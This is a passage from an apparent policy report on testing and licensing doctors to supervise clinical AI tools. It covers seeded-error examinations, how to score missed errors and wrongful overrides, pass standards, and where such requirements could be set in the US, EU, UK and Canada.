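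Multiple-choice questions are cheap to mark and can cover a lot of knowledge in an hour. They can test whether a doctor can calculate a predictive value or recognise a patient outside a tool's intended use. They are less good at testing whether a doctor would notice an error, because a question that asks what is wrong with an output has already revealed that something is. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, make a similar point about language models. Knowing that models invent facts is not the same as catching an invented fact in one's own work under time pressure. (They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills for employers, so they have an interest in the argument.)

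AI can also answer such questions by itself. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 specialty-entry examinations, and the best configuration got 94.8% right. Examiners who want to measure a doctor's own knowledge therefore need to prevent the use of AI during the examination. In *Passing is not entrusting*, a paper on certifying intensive-care specialists, Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) consider supervised knowledge examinations essential for this reason, and because doctors need to be able to recall some knowledge without any tool.

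#### Simulated cases

In a simulated case, the candidate gets a patient's details and an AI output and has to decide what to do. The examiner knows which outputs are wrong, and every candidate can be given the same outputs. A computer can present dozens of cases in an afternoon, which makes this the most practical format for measuring the catch rate and the wrongful override rate.

A simulation can also test whether the doctor looks for information that the AI lacks. In the Spanish experiment described earlier, Cusacovich and colleagues had a language model play the patient, working from a fixed set of symptoms and examination findings. An examination could use the same design and let the doctor, but not the AI tool, see the result of pressing on the patient's abdomen.

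Nica and colleagues suggest giving candidates the same problem twice, first without AI and then with an AI recommendation that contains a clinically significant error. Examiners would assess whether the candidate identified the relevant information, recognised the error, justified the treatment and revised the decision appropriately. They describe this as a proposal that still needs rigorous evaluation before use in a high-stakes examination. The test as described is also flawed, because candidates will soon learn to reject every recommendation if all of them contain errors.

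#### Observed stations

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through a series of stations and perform a set task at each, often with an actor playing the patient. Watching them shows an examiner, better than any written test, how candidates examine a wrist after an AI tool has reported no fracture, or explain to an anxious patient why they disagree with the tool.

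*A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends observed stations for testing skills, written tests for knowledge, and situational judgement tests for attitudes. In a situational judgement test, the candidate reads about a dilemma, such as a patient who questions an AI-assisted diagnosis, and chooses or rates possible responses. The consensus also recommends assessing students when they start medical school, before their clinical placements and after them.

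The consensus supplies a 100-point scale for stations in which the doctor and the AI conflict. It gives 20 points for checking the data behind the output, 30 for ethical judgement and 50 for communication with the patient. The criterion for ethical judgement is citing China's Personal Information Protection Law correctly when handling patient data. A student who noticed nothing wrong with the AI's data could still score 80, and no points depend on whether the final decision was right. A licensing board would need to give the clinical decision far more weight, though the scale may be a reasonable way to teach students to talk about AI.

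Stations are also slow. A candidate who visits ten might see only five wrong outputs, which is too few to estimate how often they catch errors.

#### Workplace assessment

A senior colleague who watches a doctor for months sees the doctor work with real patients, through interruptions and fatigue. Nica and colleagues argue that such observations should be used, alongside formal examinations, to decide how much supervision a doctor needs. They acknowledge that assessors differ, may be biased and get few chances to watch the doctor.

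If an AI tool is wrong 5% of the time, an assessor who watches a doctor handle 20 outputs should expect to see one error, and may miss it. Workplace assessment is a good way to see whether a doctor opens the original image or writes down a reason for an override, but it cannot measure what share of AI errors the doctor catches unless someone plants errors in the work.

### Building a seeded-error test

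Suppose a board wants to test emergency doctors with the invented tool from earlier that marks suspected fractures on wrist X-rays. Each candidate sees 120 patients. For each patient, the screen shows the X-ray, a short history, the physical examination findings and the tool's output, and the candidate decides whether to treat the wrist as broken. The tool is right about 90 of the patients and wrong about 30. A *seeded error* is a wrong output that the examiner includes on purpose.

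#### Choosing the patients

Most of the patients should be typical of an emergency department, with a few who are unlike those in the tool's training data. Examiners should choose the correct outputs as carefully as the wrong ones. If the correct outputs all look obviously right, a candidate can pass by rejecting anything odd. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend including statements that are surprising but true. In this test, one might be a correctly marked hairline fracture in a patient who has little pain.

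#### Choosing the errors

The best source of errors to use in the examination is a record of mistakes the tool has made. Examiners cannot safely guess these from what doctors find difficult. In the Spanish examinations, the correlation between how hard a question was for people and how hard it was for the models was only 0.40, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

For a language model, the errors should include omissions as well as false statements. Getting a model to produce them may be difficult. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused all five times, so they had a program insert errors after the model had replied. *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* (Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, 2026) reports that the American Board of Radiology prohibits generative AI for producing examination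 content, including images. This rule is sensible for ordinary questions, but the board would need an exception to show candidates a language model's real answers.

A panel of competent doctors should then work through the cases without AI, and the board should remove any case that most of them get wrong.

The examiners should also give each case to another AI system to see whether it finds the error. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, a model that had both a faulty draft and its source material corrected every error in all 15 runs. A candidate with a phone could do equally well by copying the case into a chatbot, so the exam room has to be secure. Hospitals can use a second program to catch the errors it reliably finds, so the most valuable errors for testing doctors are those that conflict with a finding the software does not receive, such as tenderness over the scaphoid.

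#### Setting the error rate

In ordinary use, the tool might be wrong 5% of the time. At that rate, a test would need 600 outputs to include 30 errors, which would take 20 hours at two minutes per output. The example test takes four hours because its error rate is 25%.

The higher error rate in the examination probably changes how candidates behave. In experiments reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who label data for AI systems missed a smaller share of targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, when only 10% of the items were targets, people missed more than half of them. A candidate who catches 70% of errors in the examination may therefore catch a smaller share at work, though they may also override fewer correct outputs.

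The board can limit the distortion by keeping the total number of errors secret and spreading them unevenly, so that candidates cannot assume an error is due. One block of 30 patients might contain 15 errors and another none.

#### Setting the time

Candidates should have about as much time per patient as they would at work, because pathologists in an experiment by Rosbach's team relied more on an AI's estimates under time pressure. The score should not reward speed. Peh and colleagues leave time out of their scores because a person who submits the AI's answer without reading it will always finish first.

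### Scoring both kinds of mistake

The examiner should count wrong outputs caught and right outputs overridden separately. Three invented candidates show why:

| Candidate | Errors caught (of 30) | Wrongful overrides (of 90) | Decisions right (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 0 | 0 | 90 (75%) |
| Rejects every output | 30 | 90 | 30 (25%) |
| Checks and decides | 21 | 2 | 109 (91%) |

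A candidate should have to meet one standard for rejecting wrong outputs and another for accepting right ones. If the board counted only errors caught, the candidate who rejected everything would get full marks. Counting all right decisions together, with a pass mark of 70%, would pass the candidate who accepted everything without looking at an X-ray. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, likewise treats accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice as different failures.

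Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates a doctor's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from the doctor's general readiness to override. The ability is

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful override rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The third candidate, with rates of 70% and 2.2%, has a *d′* of about 2.5. A candidate who caught 90% but also overrode 30% of right outputs would have a *d′* of about 1.8. The second candidate catches more errors but is worse at telling which outputs are wrong. This measure is helpful for feedback, but the pass mark should still depend on the two separate rates, because two doctors with the same *d′* can make very different mistakes.

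#### Asking for the doctor's own answer first

If candidates answer some cases before seeing the AI's output, the examiner can also find out why they failed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements between a person and an AI into four outcomes: the person keeps a right answer, gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, accepts the AI's correction of a wrong answer, or refuses that correction.

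A candidate who often gives up right answers needs practice in standing by the evidence, while one who starts with the same wrong answer as the AI needs to learn more medicine. Collecting two answers per case takes longer, so a board might ask for both in only a third of the cases.

### When a doctor's review improves on the AI

As in the earlier example of the mole classifier, a doctor's review helps only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, the doctor corrects a share (1 − *a*)*c* of all decisions and spoils a share *aw*:

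change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

Suppose the AI is 95% accurate and the doctor catches 60% of its errors. Review then adds 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 percentage points, to accuracy. If the doctor also wrongly overrides 4% of the right outputs, review takes away 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8 points. Accuracy is then 0.8 points lower than if nobody had checked, and patients are worse off. If the doctor wrongly overrides only 1%, the loss is 0.95 points and review raises accuracy by about 2 points overall.

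Review breaks even when *w* = *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. For a doctor who catches 60% of errors, the limit falls quickly as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | Highest wrongful override rate at which review does no net harm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

With the 99% accurate tool, a doctor who caught most of the errors but wrongly overrode one in every 100 correct outputs would do more harm than good.

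The formula assumes that every decision is either right or wrong and that the doctor's rates are the same at work as in the test. It also leaves out the cost and delay of checking. The table keeps the catch rate at 60% as the AI improves, which is probably optimistic because the errors a better tool still makes are likely to be harder to catch.

#### Medical skill and reliance

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who decides first and then sees an AI's advice. It can be rearranged to show where the two rates come from. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and the doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, then:

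catch rate = share right unaided × share of those answers kept against wrong advice

wrongful override rate = share wrong unaided × share of those answers kept against right advice

A doctor who is right unaided 75% of the time, and who keeps 80% of those right answers when the AI's advice is wrong, has a catch rate of 60%. If the same doctor rejects the AI's correct advice in 16% of the cases they would get wrong unaided, their wrongful override rate is 4%. These are the rates of the doctor whose review lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

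Now suppose that more training raises the doctor's unaided accuracy to 85% and nothing else changes, including the doctor's attitude to AI. The catch rate rises to 68%, the wrongful override rate falls to 2.4%, and review improves accuracy by 1.1 points. The gain would be smaller if doctors and AI tend to find the same cases hard, but the improvement is another reason to test clinical skill together with supervision.

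#### Weighing the harm

A missed fracture is usually worse than an unnecessary splint, so the board may want to weight mistakes by their likely harm. If *H* is the average harm that the doctor prevents by catching an error and *K* the average harm of a wrongful override, review does more good than harm when

(1 − *a*)*cH* > *awK*

For the doctor with a 4% wrongful override rate, this holds if *H* is at least 1.27 times *K*.

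A doctor's error can harm a patient as much as the AI's. If the tool correctly marks a fracture and the doctor overrides it, the patient goes home with a broken wrist, just as if the tool had missed it. The examination should therefore weight each error according to the patient and the final decision. If a missed fracture counts for 5 points and an unnecessary splint for 1, a candidate who removes ten false marks gains 10 points but loses them all by dismissing two true ones.

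The same reasoning shows how strong the evidence should be before a doctor overrides an output. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula from signal detection theory. If an AI is right 95% of the time, and missing an AI error is as harmful as overriding a correct output, the doctor should override only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right (0.95/0.05). If missing an error is five times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 4.

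If 25% of the outputs in an examination are wrong and the harms are equal, the threshold is only 3. Candidates who adapted perfectly to the test would be far too ready to override the tool at work. Examiners could reduce this problem by telling candidates to treat each output as if it came from a tool that is 95% accurate, though candidates may not believe that figure.

### How many errors a fair test needs

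If a candidate catches 7 of 10 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 35% to 93%, using the exact binomial method. Either an excellent supervisor or a poor one could get this score by chance.

With a pass mark of 7 out of 10, about 17% of doctors whose true catch rate is 50% would pass, and 12% of those whose true rate is 80% would fail. A test that can affect someone's right to work should do better. The table gives the number of cases needed to keep both kinds of mistake at 5% or less:

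| To tell apart | Cases needed | Standard to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rates of 50% and 80% | 30 wrong outputs | Catch at least 20 |
| Catch rates of 60% and 80% | 60 wrong outputs | Catch at least 43 |
| Wrongful override rates of 10% and 2% | 90 right outputs | Override no more than 4 |
| Wrongful override rates of 4% and 1% | About 260 right outputs | Override no more than 5 |

The example test, with 30 wrong outputs and 90 right ones, can therefore separate good supervisors from clearly weak ones. But it is too small to distinguish a wrongful override rate of 1% from one of 4%, and that difference determines whether a doctor's review helps when the AI is 95% accurate. A candidate who only just passed, with 20 errors caught and 4 wrongful overrides, would make such a tool slightly less accurate if those rates held at work. To tell the two rates apart, the board would need a test of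 about 290 outputs, lasting nearly ten hours.

These numbers are minimums because they assume that every seeded error is equally hard and that a candidate's results on different errors are independent. Real candidates do better on some kinds of case than others. Peh and colleagues cite research on practical examinations in which scores depended heavily on which tasks each person got. A doctor who is good at spotting scaphoid fractures may be poor at recognising a child's growth plates, so a set of 30 errors should cover many kinds of case.

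A good way to save time is to give everyone the four-hour test and ask only those near the pass mark to take a second one. The board would need to set the standards for the two stages together, because a second test gives weak candidates another chance to pass by luck. Putting ten errors into one long AI summary would also save time, but it is a worse method. A candidate who misreads the patient's history at the start may miss all ten, so they don't count as ten separate tests.

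### Setting the standard

Examining bodies often set a pass mark with the Angoff method. Judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this person would succeed on each item. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each item. If the estimated chance of catching an error averages 0.67 across the 30 errors, the pass mark is 20.

The method depends on the judges knowing what a barely competent doctor can do. They may know this for reading X-rays but have little experience of how well such doctors supervise AI. They also know which outputs are wrong, which can make an error seem easier to spot than it is. They should therefore see how competent doctors did on the same cases without AI before they settle on an estimate. The board should also put the proposed standard into the break-even formula. If a doctor could pass while making the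 tool's decisions worse on balance, the board should justify the pass mark, for example by showing that the errors doctors catch are more harmful than those they introduce.

Boards may also want to fail any candidate who misses a particularly dangerous error, whatever their total score. Some licensing examinations do this. Peh and colleagues describe data from one medical school in which many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. But the list of such errors has to be short, because a good doctor with a 95% chance of catching each of five errors still has a 23% chance of missing at least one.

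Peh and colleagues would automatically fail candidates only for errors that a competent person working without AI would almost never make. With the fracture tool, one such error might be to trust the tool when it marks nothing and send home a patient whose bone is visibly out of place. Missing a hairline fracture would affect only the total score.

### Keeping the test current

A test made from one tool's errors goes out of date when the tool changes. Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a new version of the test, because it can alter how hard every question is. Small edits to the test materials can also change how often the model makes a mistake. When they added six facts to the materials for one task, the human's job stayed the same, but the share of runs in which the model made a certain mistake fell from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10.

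A test with stored outputs is fair to candidates who sit it in different months because it stays the same, but it can stop reflecting current practice. If new versions of the fracture tool no longer mistake old fractures for new ones, doctors who practise looking for that error are preparing for a problem they won't meet. The board could replace a third of the cases each year with errors from current systems, and keep some old cases to check whether the new test is harder or easier.

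Leaks are a particular danger, because a candidate who has heard that the patient with the blue cast has a missed fracture can catch that error without any skill. From 2028, USMLE will hold its three examinations on a total of 45 days a year, partly for security, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE to Limit Testing Dates Starting in 2028* (2026). A seeded-error test would need similar precautions and a large bank of cases. The question bank in the Chinese consensus needs only 50 items, which may be enough for teaching but would not stay secret for long in a national examination.

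### Whether a good score means safer care

Candidates in an examination expect errors, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. The clinicians described earlier, who read chest X-rays, followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced how far participants adopted an AI's bias, but they were not medical experts and the task was a simulation.

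A doctor will probably catch more errors in an examination, where they are looking for them, than during a night shift. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A doctor who misses most of the errors with four hours, a quiet room and a strong suspicion that something is wrong is unlikely to do better at work. A doctor who scores well has shown that they can catch the errors, but they may still miss them when nobody is testing them.

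Research cited by Peh and colleagues gives some indirect reason to expect the scores to be useful. It suggests that tests that ask people to do a sample of the job are among the better predictors of job performance, although the estimates vary. Tests of working with AI have not yet been shown to predict job performance. Peh and colleagues' own evidence comes from simulated candidates, and they say they still need to compare scores with supervisors' judgements of real work. Nica and colleagues report no trial of their two-step design, and the Chinese consensus relies on expert opinion about what to assess.

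A board could start to fill this gap without putting anyone's licence at risk. It could give several hundred volunteers the seeded-error test, then measure how many errors they catch when some are planted in their routine work, with safeguards to correct each error before it reaches a patient. If doctors with high scores caught many more of the planted errors than doctors with low scores, the board would have a case for making the test count towards licensing. If they caught about the same number, the test would still be useful for teaching, but failing a doctor on it would be unfair.

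## Where the requirement should attach and how it should be renewed

A test of supervision changes nothing until somebody with authority over doctors requires it. The requirement could attach to the general licence, to continuing education at renewal, to a specialty certificate, to a hospital privilege for a named tool, or to a separate permit. The speeds in this table are rough estimates:

| | Who enforces it | How fast it can change | Main cost | Which doctors it misses |
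|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General licence** | State medical board | Several years | Developing and running an examination | Most doctors who already have a licence |
| **Continuing education** | State board, at renewal | One to two years | A few hours for every doctor | Those who attend but learn little |
| **Specialty certificate** | Specialty board | One to several years | New examination questions and cases | Those without a current certificate |
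| **Hospital privilege** | Hospital | Weeks | Training and records for each tool | Those in private offices |
| **Separate permit** | State or federal agency | Several years if it needs a law | Applications, and fewer doctors using the tool | Those who use a tool the permit doesn't cover |

### Five places for the requirement

#### The general licence

The licence is the only check every doctor must pass, and some legislators already treat it as enough to use AI. A Texas law lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence and meet certain other conditions, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*.

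Adding AI to the licensing examination would test new doctors but not those who have already passed it. A board could test everyone at renewal, but the United States has roughly a million licensed doctors, so the four-hour test described earlier would take them about four million hours in total. The licence is also a poor place for rules about particular tools. FSMB warned in its 2024 policy that attempts to regulate specific applications of AI would fail because regulation cannot keep pace with the technology.

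A state board can suspend a doctor. It could use that power to enforce a short, general rule that doctors must not rely on a tool they haven't learned to supervise, and leave hospitals and specialty boards to define the training.

#### Continuing education at renewal

Most boards could add this requirement to their existing continuing education rules. Of the 67 boards in FSMB's *Continuing Medical Education Board-by-Board Overview* (2026), 63 require at least 15 hours of continuing education a year and 55 require particular topics. Alabama gave its active doctors from January 2025 to the end of that year to complete a course on professional boundaries. Texas is taking longer over nutrition. Its legislature passed a requirement in 2025 that starts in January 2027, and the course depends on guidelines from a new advisory committee, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Getting Credit*.

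A board can also limit a training requirement to the doctors who need it. California requires extra education in geriatric medicine only from general internists and family physicians with more than a quarter of their patients aged 65 or over. A state could similarly require AI training only from doctors who use AI in diagnosis or treatment.

Enforcement can be nearly automatic. Texas doctors need 48 credits every 24 months and cannot renew their licences if the board cannot verify those credits, according to TMLT's *New CME requirements begin September 1*. For one free course that applies only to certain specialties, the board's website blocks renewal until its system shows the course as complete.

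The drawback is that boards mostly count hours. The doctors in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of AI training and still did much worse when the advice contained errors, so two hours of lectures may achieve very little. A board could ask for practice instead. Since July 2026, Illinois has had to accept simulation training from approved sponsors as continuing education, so a session where doctors practise spotting errors planted in a tool's advice, with feedback after each one, could count there.

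FSMB's 2024 policy only urges doctors to take AI education, although *FSMB recommendations on use of AI in clinical care*, a notice from CLEAR, an association of licensing bodies, reports that the policy recommends requiring it.

#### The specialty certificate

Specialty boards can test radiologists on scans and obstetricians on fetal monitors, which state boards cannot easily do. Specialty boards can also adopt training that a professional society has developed. Since about 2010, the American Board of Surgery has required general surgeons to pass a test of keyhole surgery skills that the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) helped create. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has already published a curriculum on using AI safely in endoscopy.

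Under ABIM's rules, though, an internist might take a knowledge assessment only once in ten years, and most AI tools will change many times in that period. Specialty boards are therefore better suited to testing the skills a field needs with any tool, such as reading the original scan and noticing when the AI's output conflicts with it.

State boards could accept specialty certification as meeting the requirement, so that certified doctors don't have to do the same work twice. Twenty-eight of the 67 boards accept substitutes for continuing education, and in Alabama, Alaska and Idaho these include gaining or renewing a specialty certificate. But a state that accepted certification for this purpose should check that the specialty's examination covers supervising AI.

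#### A hospital privilege for a named tool

Hospitals can set rules for the exact tool they have bought and change them within weeks. The precedent is robotic surgery, where each hospital decides what a surgeon must do before operating alone. The requirements are usually a course from the manufacturer, practice in a laboratory and a few operations under an experienced colleague.

In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The surgeon had done two robotic operations under supervision, and this was the first without it. Taylor had a body mass index of 39, while the manufacturer advised surgeons new to the robot to choose patients below 30. Taylor suffered serious complications. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, partly because the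 hospital decides who may use the machine.

The hospital counted two supervised operations, but these were little evidence of whether the surgeon would choose suitable patients. An AI privilege that required only a training video would have the same weakness. The ruling is also relevant to the hospital's obligations, because a hospital can teach doctors about a tool's limits only if the maker discloses them.

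A hospital wants doctors to use a tool it has paid for, so it may set an easy standard. Hospital privileges also don't cover a dermatologist who uses a mole classifier in a private office.

#### A separate permit

A permit could cover that dermatologist, but the US experience with buprenorphine, a drug that treats opioid addiction, is discouraging. A law passed in 2000 required doctors to take eight hours of training and obtain a federal waiver before prescribing it for addiction. The waiver at first limited each doctor to 30 patients. Congress later opened it to nurse practitioners, who needed 24 hours of training. Critics pointed out that doctors could prescribe more dangerous opioids for pain with no such training. The health department's inspector general found that 40% of US counties had no prescriber with a waiver in 2018.

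Congress abolished the buprenorphine waiver in December 2022. Chua and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024 that more clinicians then prescribed the drug, but the number of patients receiving it barely changed. The waiver was therefore probably not the only obstacle, and removing a permit may not undo all the reluctance that had developed around a treatment.

Congress replaced the waiver with a one-time requirement that almost everyone registered to prescribe controlled drugs complete eight hours of training on addiction. Because the training was tied to a registration doctors already wanted, they could not avoid it by declining to treat addiction.

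Mammography offers a better model for a permit. Under federal rules, a doctor needs eight hours of training in a new method, such as three-dimensional mammography, before reading those images independently. Doctors must also read at least 960 mammograms every two years and earn 15 education credits every three years. Those who read too few must work under supervision until they requalify. Inspectors check the doctors' records at the clinic. Clinics need a federal certificate to operate, so the rules cover small private clinics as well as hospitals.

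Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported in 1997 that the law behind these rules had improved the quality of mammography without causing widespread access problems. The eight-hour rule only took effect in 1999, so this finding can't show whether eight hours is the right amount. The rule also doesn't require a test at the end.

A permit of this kind suits a service that needs special equipment and happens in places inspectors can visit. It would suit a language model badly, because a doctor without the permit could open a chatbot on a phone. For most AI tools, the risk of discouraging useful ones seems greater than the benefit of another permit. (Licences for AI systems themselves are a different proposal, which a later section covers.)

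### Credentials for particular tools

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the surgical society SAGES, makes the fullest argument for attaching the requirement to particular tools. It proposes that surgeons obtain a credential for each AI tool they use in patient care.

They argue that learning an AI system differs from learning a new instrument. A surgeon learns a new stapler largely by handling it, but to supervise an AI tool, the surgeon must know its limits, interpret its output and recognise when to override it. Repetition may not teach this if the surgeon cannot see how the tool reaches its answers. A surgeon could also use a tool on 100 patients without encountering its most dangerous error, which training can present at the start.

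The paper proposes that hospitals get course content from specialty societies, just as they combine their own checks on a doctor with a specialty certificate. Many hospitals lack the money and technical staff to write a course for every tool. One society could write a course on a tool that 300 hospitals use, and each hospital would add its own threshold and test results.

Hashimoto and colleagues also want credentials to show patients and courts clearly whether a surgeon is competent. They call a credential an "objective, binary confirmation of competence", and suggest that a surgeon who lacked one and did not disclose this could be in breach of the duty to obtain informed consent, even if the operation met the standard of care. But competence is a matter of degree. A candidate who catches 20 of 30 seeded errors and one who catches 19 are almost equally good, and chance could easily reverse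 their scores. Hashimoto and colleagues offer no evidence that surgeons with such credentials make fewer errors. Societies like SAGES would also gain influence, and perhaps income, from issuing them.

#### When a hospital has dozens of tools

The main practical objection is the amount of work. Suppose a hospital has 500 doctors, each of whom uses five AI tools. If the credential for each tool takes two hours, the doctors need 5,000 hours in total. If each tool changes twice a year and doctors must repeat the training each time, they need another 10,000 hours a year. That is the working time of five or six full-time doctors, and many of the hours would go on minor changes to software that does little harm when it fails. Doctors under that pressure would probably click through the training without reading it.

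The hospital can avoid this by requiring a credential only where an error could seriously harm a patient and the doctor is supposed to catch it. Doctors using software that drafts letters, for example, would need only the general training that every doctor gets. If doctors then need credentials for an average of one tool each, the first round takes 1,000 hours. Twenty-minute briefings on two updates a year add about 333 hours a year.

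Similar tools could also share most of a credential. A doctor who has learned to supervise one fracture detector already knows to examine the patient and look at the original X-ray. To supervise a second detector, the doctor needs to learn only how its patients, scores and errors differ.

Some requirements should be built into the software rather than left to the doctor's memory. Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a surgeon who holds the right credential but applies a tool developed from Crohn's disease cases to someone with ulcerative colitis, a related bowel disease. They want developers to build in limits on the kinds of case a tool can be used for. If the tool can read the diagnosis in the patient's record, it can block such use automatically, which is more reliable than a training course. The doctor still has to deal with differences the software cannot detect.

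The white paper also recommends a hospital-wide list of approved AI tools, like the list of drugs a pharmacy stocks, and a senior officer to oversee the tools. Without the list, the hospital wouldn't know which credentials its doctors need. Staff who monitor how doctors use the tools could work like the pharmacists who check prescriptions on wards.

The best place for tool-specific requirements therefore seems to be a privilege for high-risk tools. Continuing education would cover what every doctor needs, and the specialty certificate would cover skills common to a field. Privileges would not cover tools used in private offices, but a state board could narrow that gap by requiring doctors who use a high-risk tool outside a hospital to complete the same society course, and by checking a sample of them. Colorado already audits up to 5% of licence renewals for continuing education.

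### Rules in other countries

#### The European Union

The EU places its duties mainly on organisations, and in 2026 it weakened one duty and postponed another. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The new version, in force since July 2026, requires only measures to "support the development of AI literacy". The EU added that organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

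The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, explains that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones in particular. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the European Commission wanted to remove the direct duty on organisations altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form. A hospital that offers its doctors a reasonable AI course could probably comply with Article 4 even if some of them learn nothing.

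The stricter duty, in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For a hospital, this is close to granting a clinician privileges for a named tool. A matching duty in Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias.

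Neither duty applies yet. The amendment postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including those for emergency patient triage. The date for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

Even then, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission may also limit some duties for AI in regulated products where other EU law protects people at least as well. This power covers the maker's duty to design for oversight (Article 14) but not the hospital's duty to appoint competent people (Article 26).

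The Act does not define "necessary competence" for a doctor. A hospital could use the standard described earlier as its definition, and it has until 2028 to find out whether its doctors can meet that standard.

#### The United Kingdom

The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the UK, has relied mainly on general standards. The current edition of its *Good medical practice*, in force since January 2024, requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence. That requirement covers a doctor who uses an AI tool without understanding it, but it leaves the doctor to judge how much understanding is enough.

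The UK has a more suitable renewal system than most US states. Doctors normally renew their licences every five years through *revalidation*, which draws on yearly appraisals of their whole practice. A radiologist could bring the results of a seeded-error test to an appraisal, and the appraiser could ask why they missed any errors. The General Medical Council could introduce this without a new examination, though appraisers would need to know enough about AI to ask good questions.

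#### Canada

FMRAC, the federation of Canada's medical regulators, concluded in June 2022 that it was too early to recommend even minimum guidance for doctors on AI. Its working group had studied the matter since 2019. FMRAC wanted more evidence from real use, and noted that tools take time to reach clinics after the national regulator approves them. In the meantime, it said doctors should treat AI like any other technology or drug, know its risks and limits, and keep their own skills up to date.

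This was reasonable for tools that hospitals bought slowly and regulators had approved. But ChatGPT appeared five months later, and doctors could use it without waiting for a hospital or regulator. Canada's provincial colleges, which license doctors, have since published their own advice, including Alberta's 2023 advice on AI-generated patient records.

Waiting for evidence also has a drawback that the federation did not discuss. Regulators can learn how well doctors supervise AI only if someone tests the doctors, and hospitals have little reason to test them if the regulator sets no expectations. The federation could have asked for voluntary testing without setting a standard.

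### Retraining when a tool changes

A doctor's knowledge of an AI tool can go out of date when the tool is updated, and regulators do not always review the update first. The FDA lets a maker submit a plan for expected modifications when it first seeks authorisation, and then make them without a new application. That is sensible for the software, but the arrangement does not check that doctors know what has changed.

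The size of an update is a poor guide to whether doctors need retraining. Rewriting half the code may leave every output the same, while moving one threshold could double the number of alerts. Doctors may need retraining even when an update makes the tool more accurate. Suppose a hospital runs two versions of its fracture tool on the same 1,000 stored X-rays, and the old version gets 50 wrong while the new one gets 40 wrong. If the old version also got only 15 of those 40 wrong, the other 25 are new errors. Doctors may never have learned to look for errors of that kind, so they could catch a smaller share of the new version's errors.

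Hospitals should therefore decide by comparing the outputs of the two versions:

| What changes | What the doctor should do before using the new version |
|---|---|
| Speed or security, with the same outputs | Nothing |
| The alert threshold, or how often alerts are right | Read a notice with the new figures |
| The patients or purpose for which the tool is valid | Pass a short test on which patients now qualify |
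| The way the screen shows scores, reasons or confidence | Practise on a few cases with the new display |
| The kinds of error the tool makes | Practise on examples of the new errors, then pass a short test |

The display belongs in the table because it can affect how readily doctors follow wrong advice, as the radiology trial by Spitzer's team suggested.

A hospital can do this only if the maker gives it notice and lets it run the new version before release, so it should put both conditions in the purchase contract. Some companies replace the language model behind a product without telling customers. If the maker will not promise notice, the hospital can run the same test questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers, although this will miss changes that affect only rare cases.

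Drift can change a tool's errors without any update, and the hospital should respond to it as it would to an update. A doctor returning from a year's leave also needs to catch up on everything that changed.

### Whether doctors lose skill

The other reason for renewal is that doctors' skills may fade, though the evidence is mixed. Almost all the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

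#### The Polish study

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

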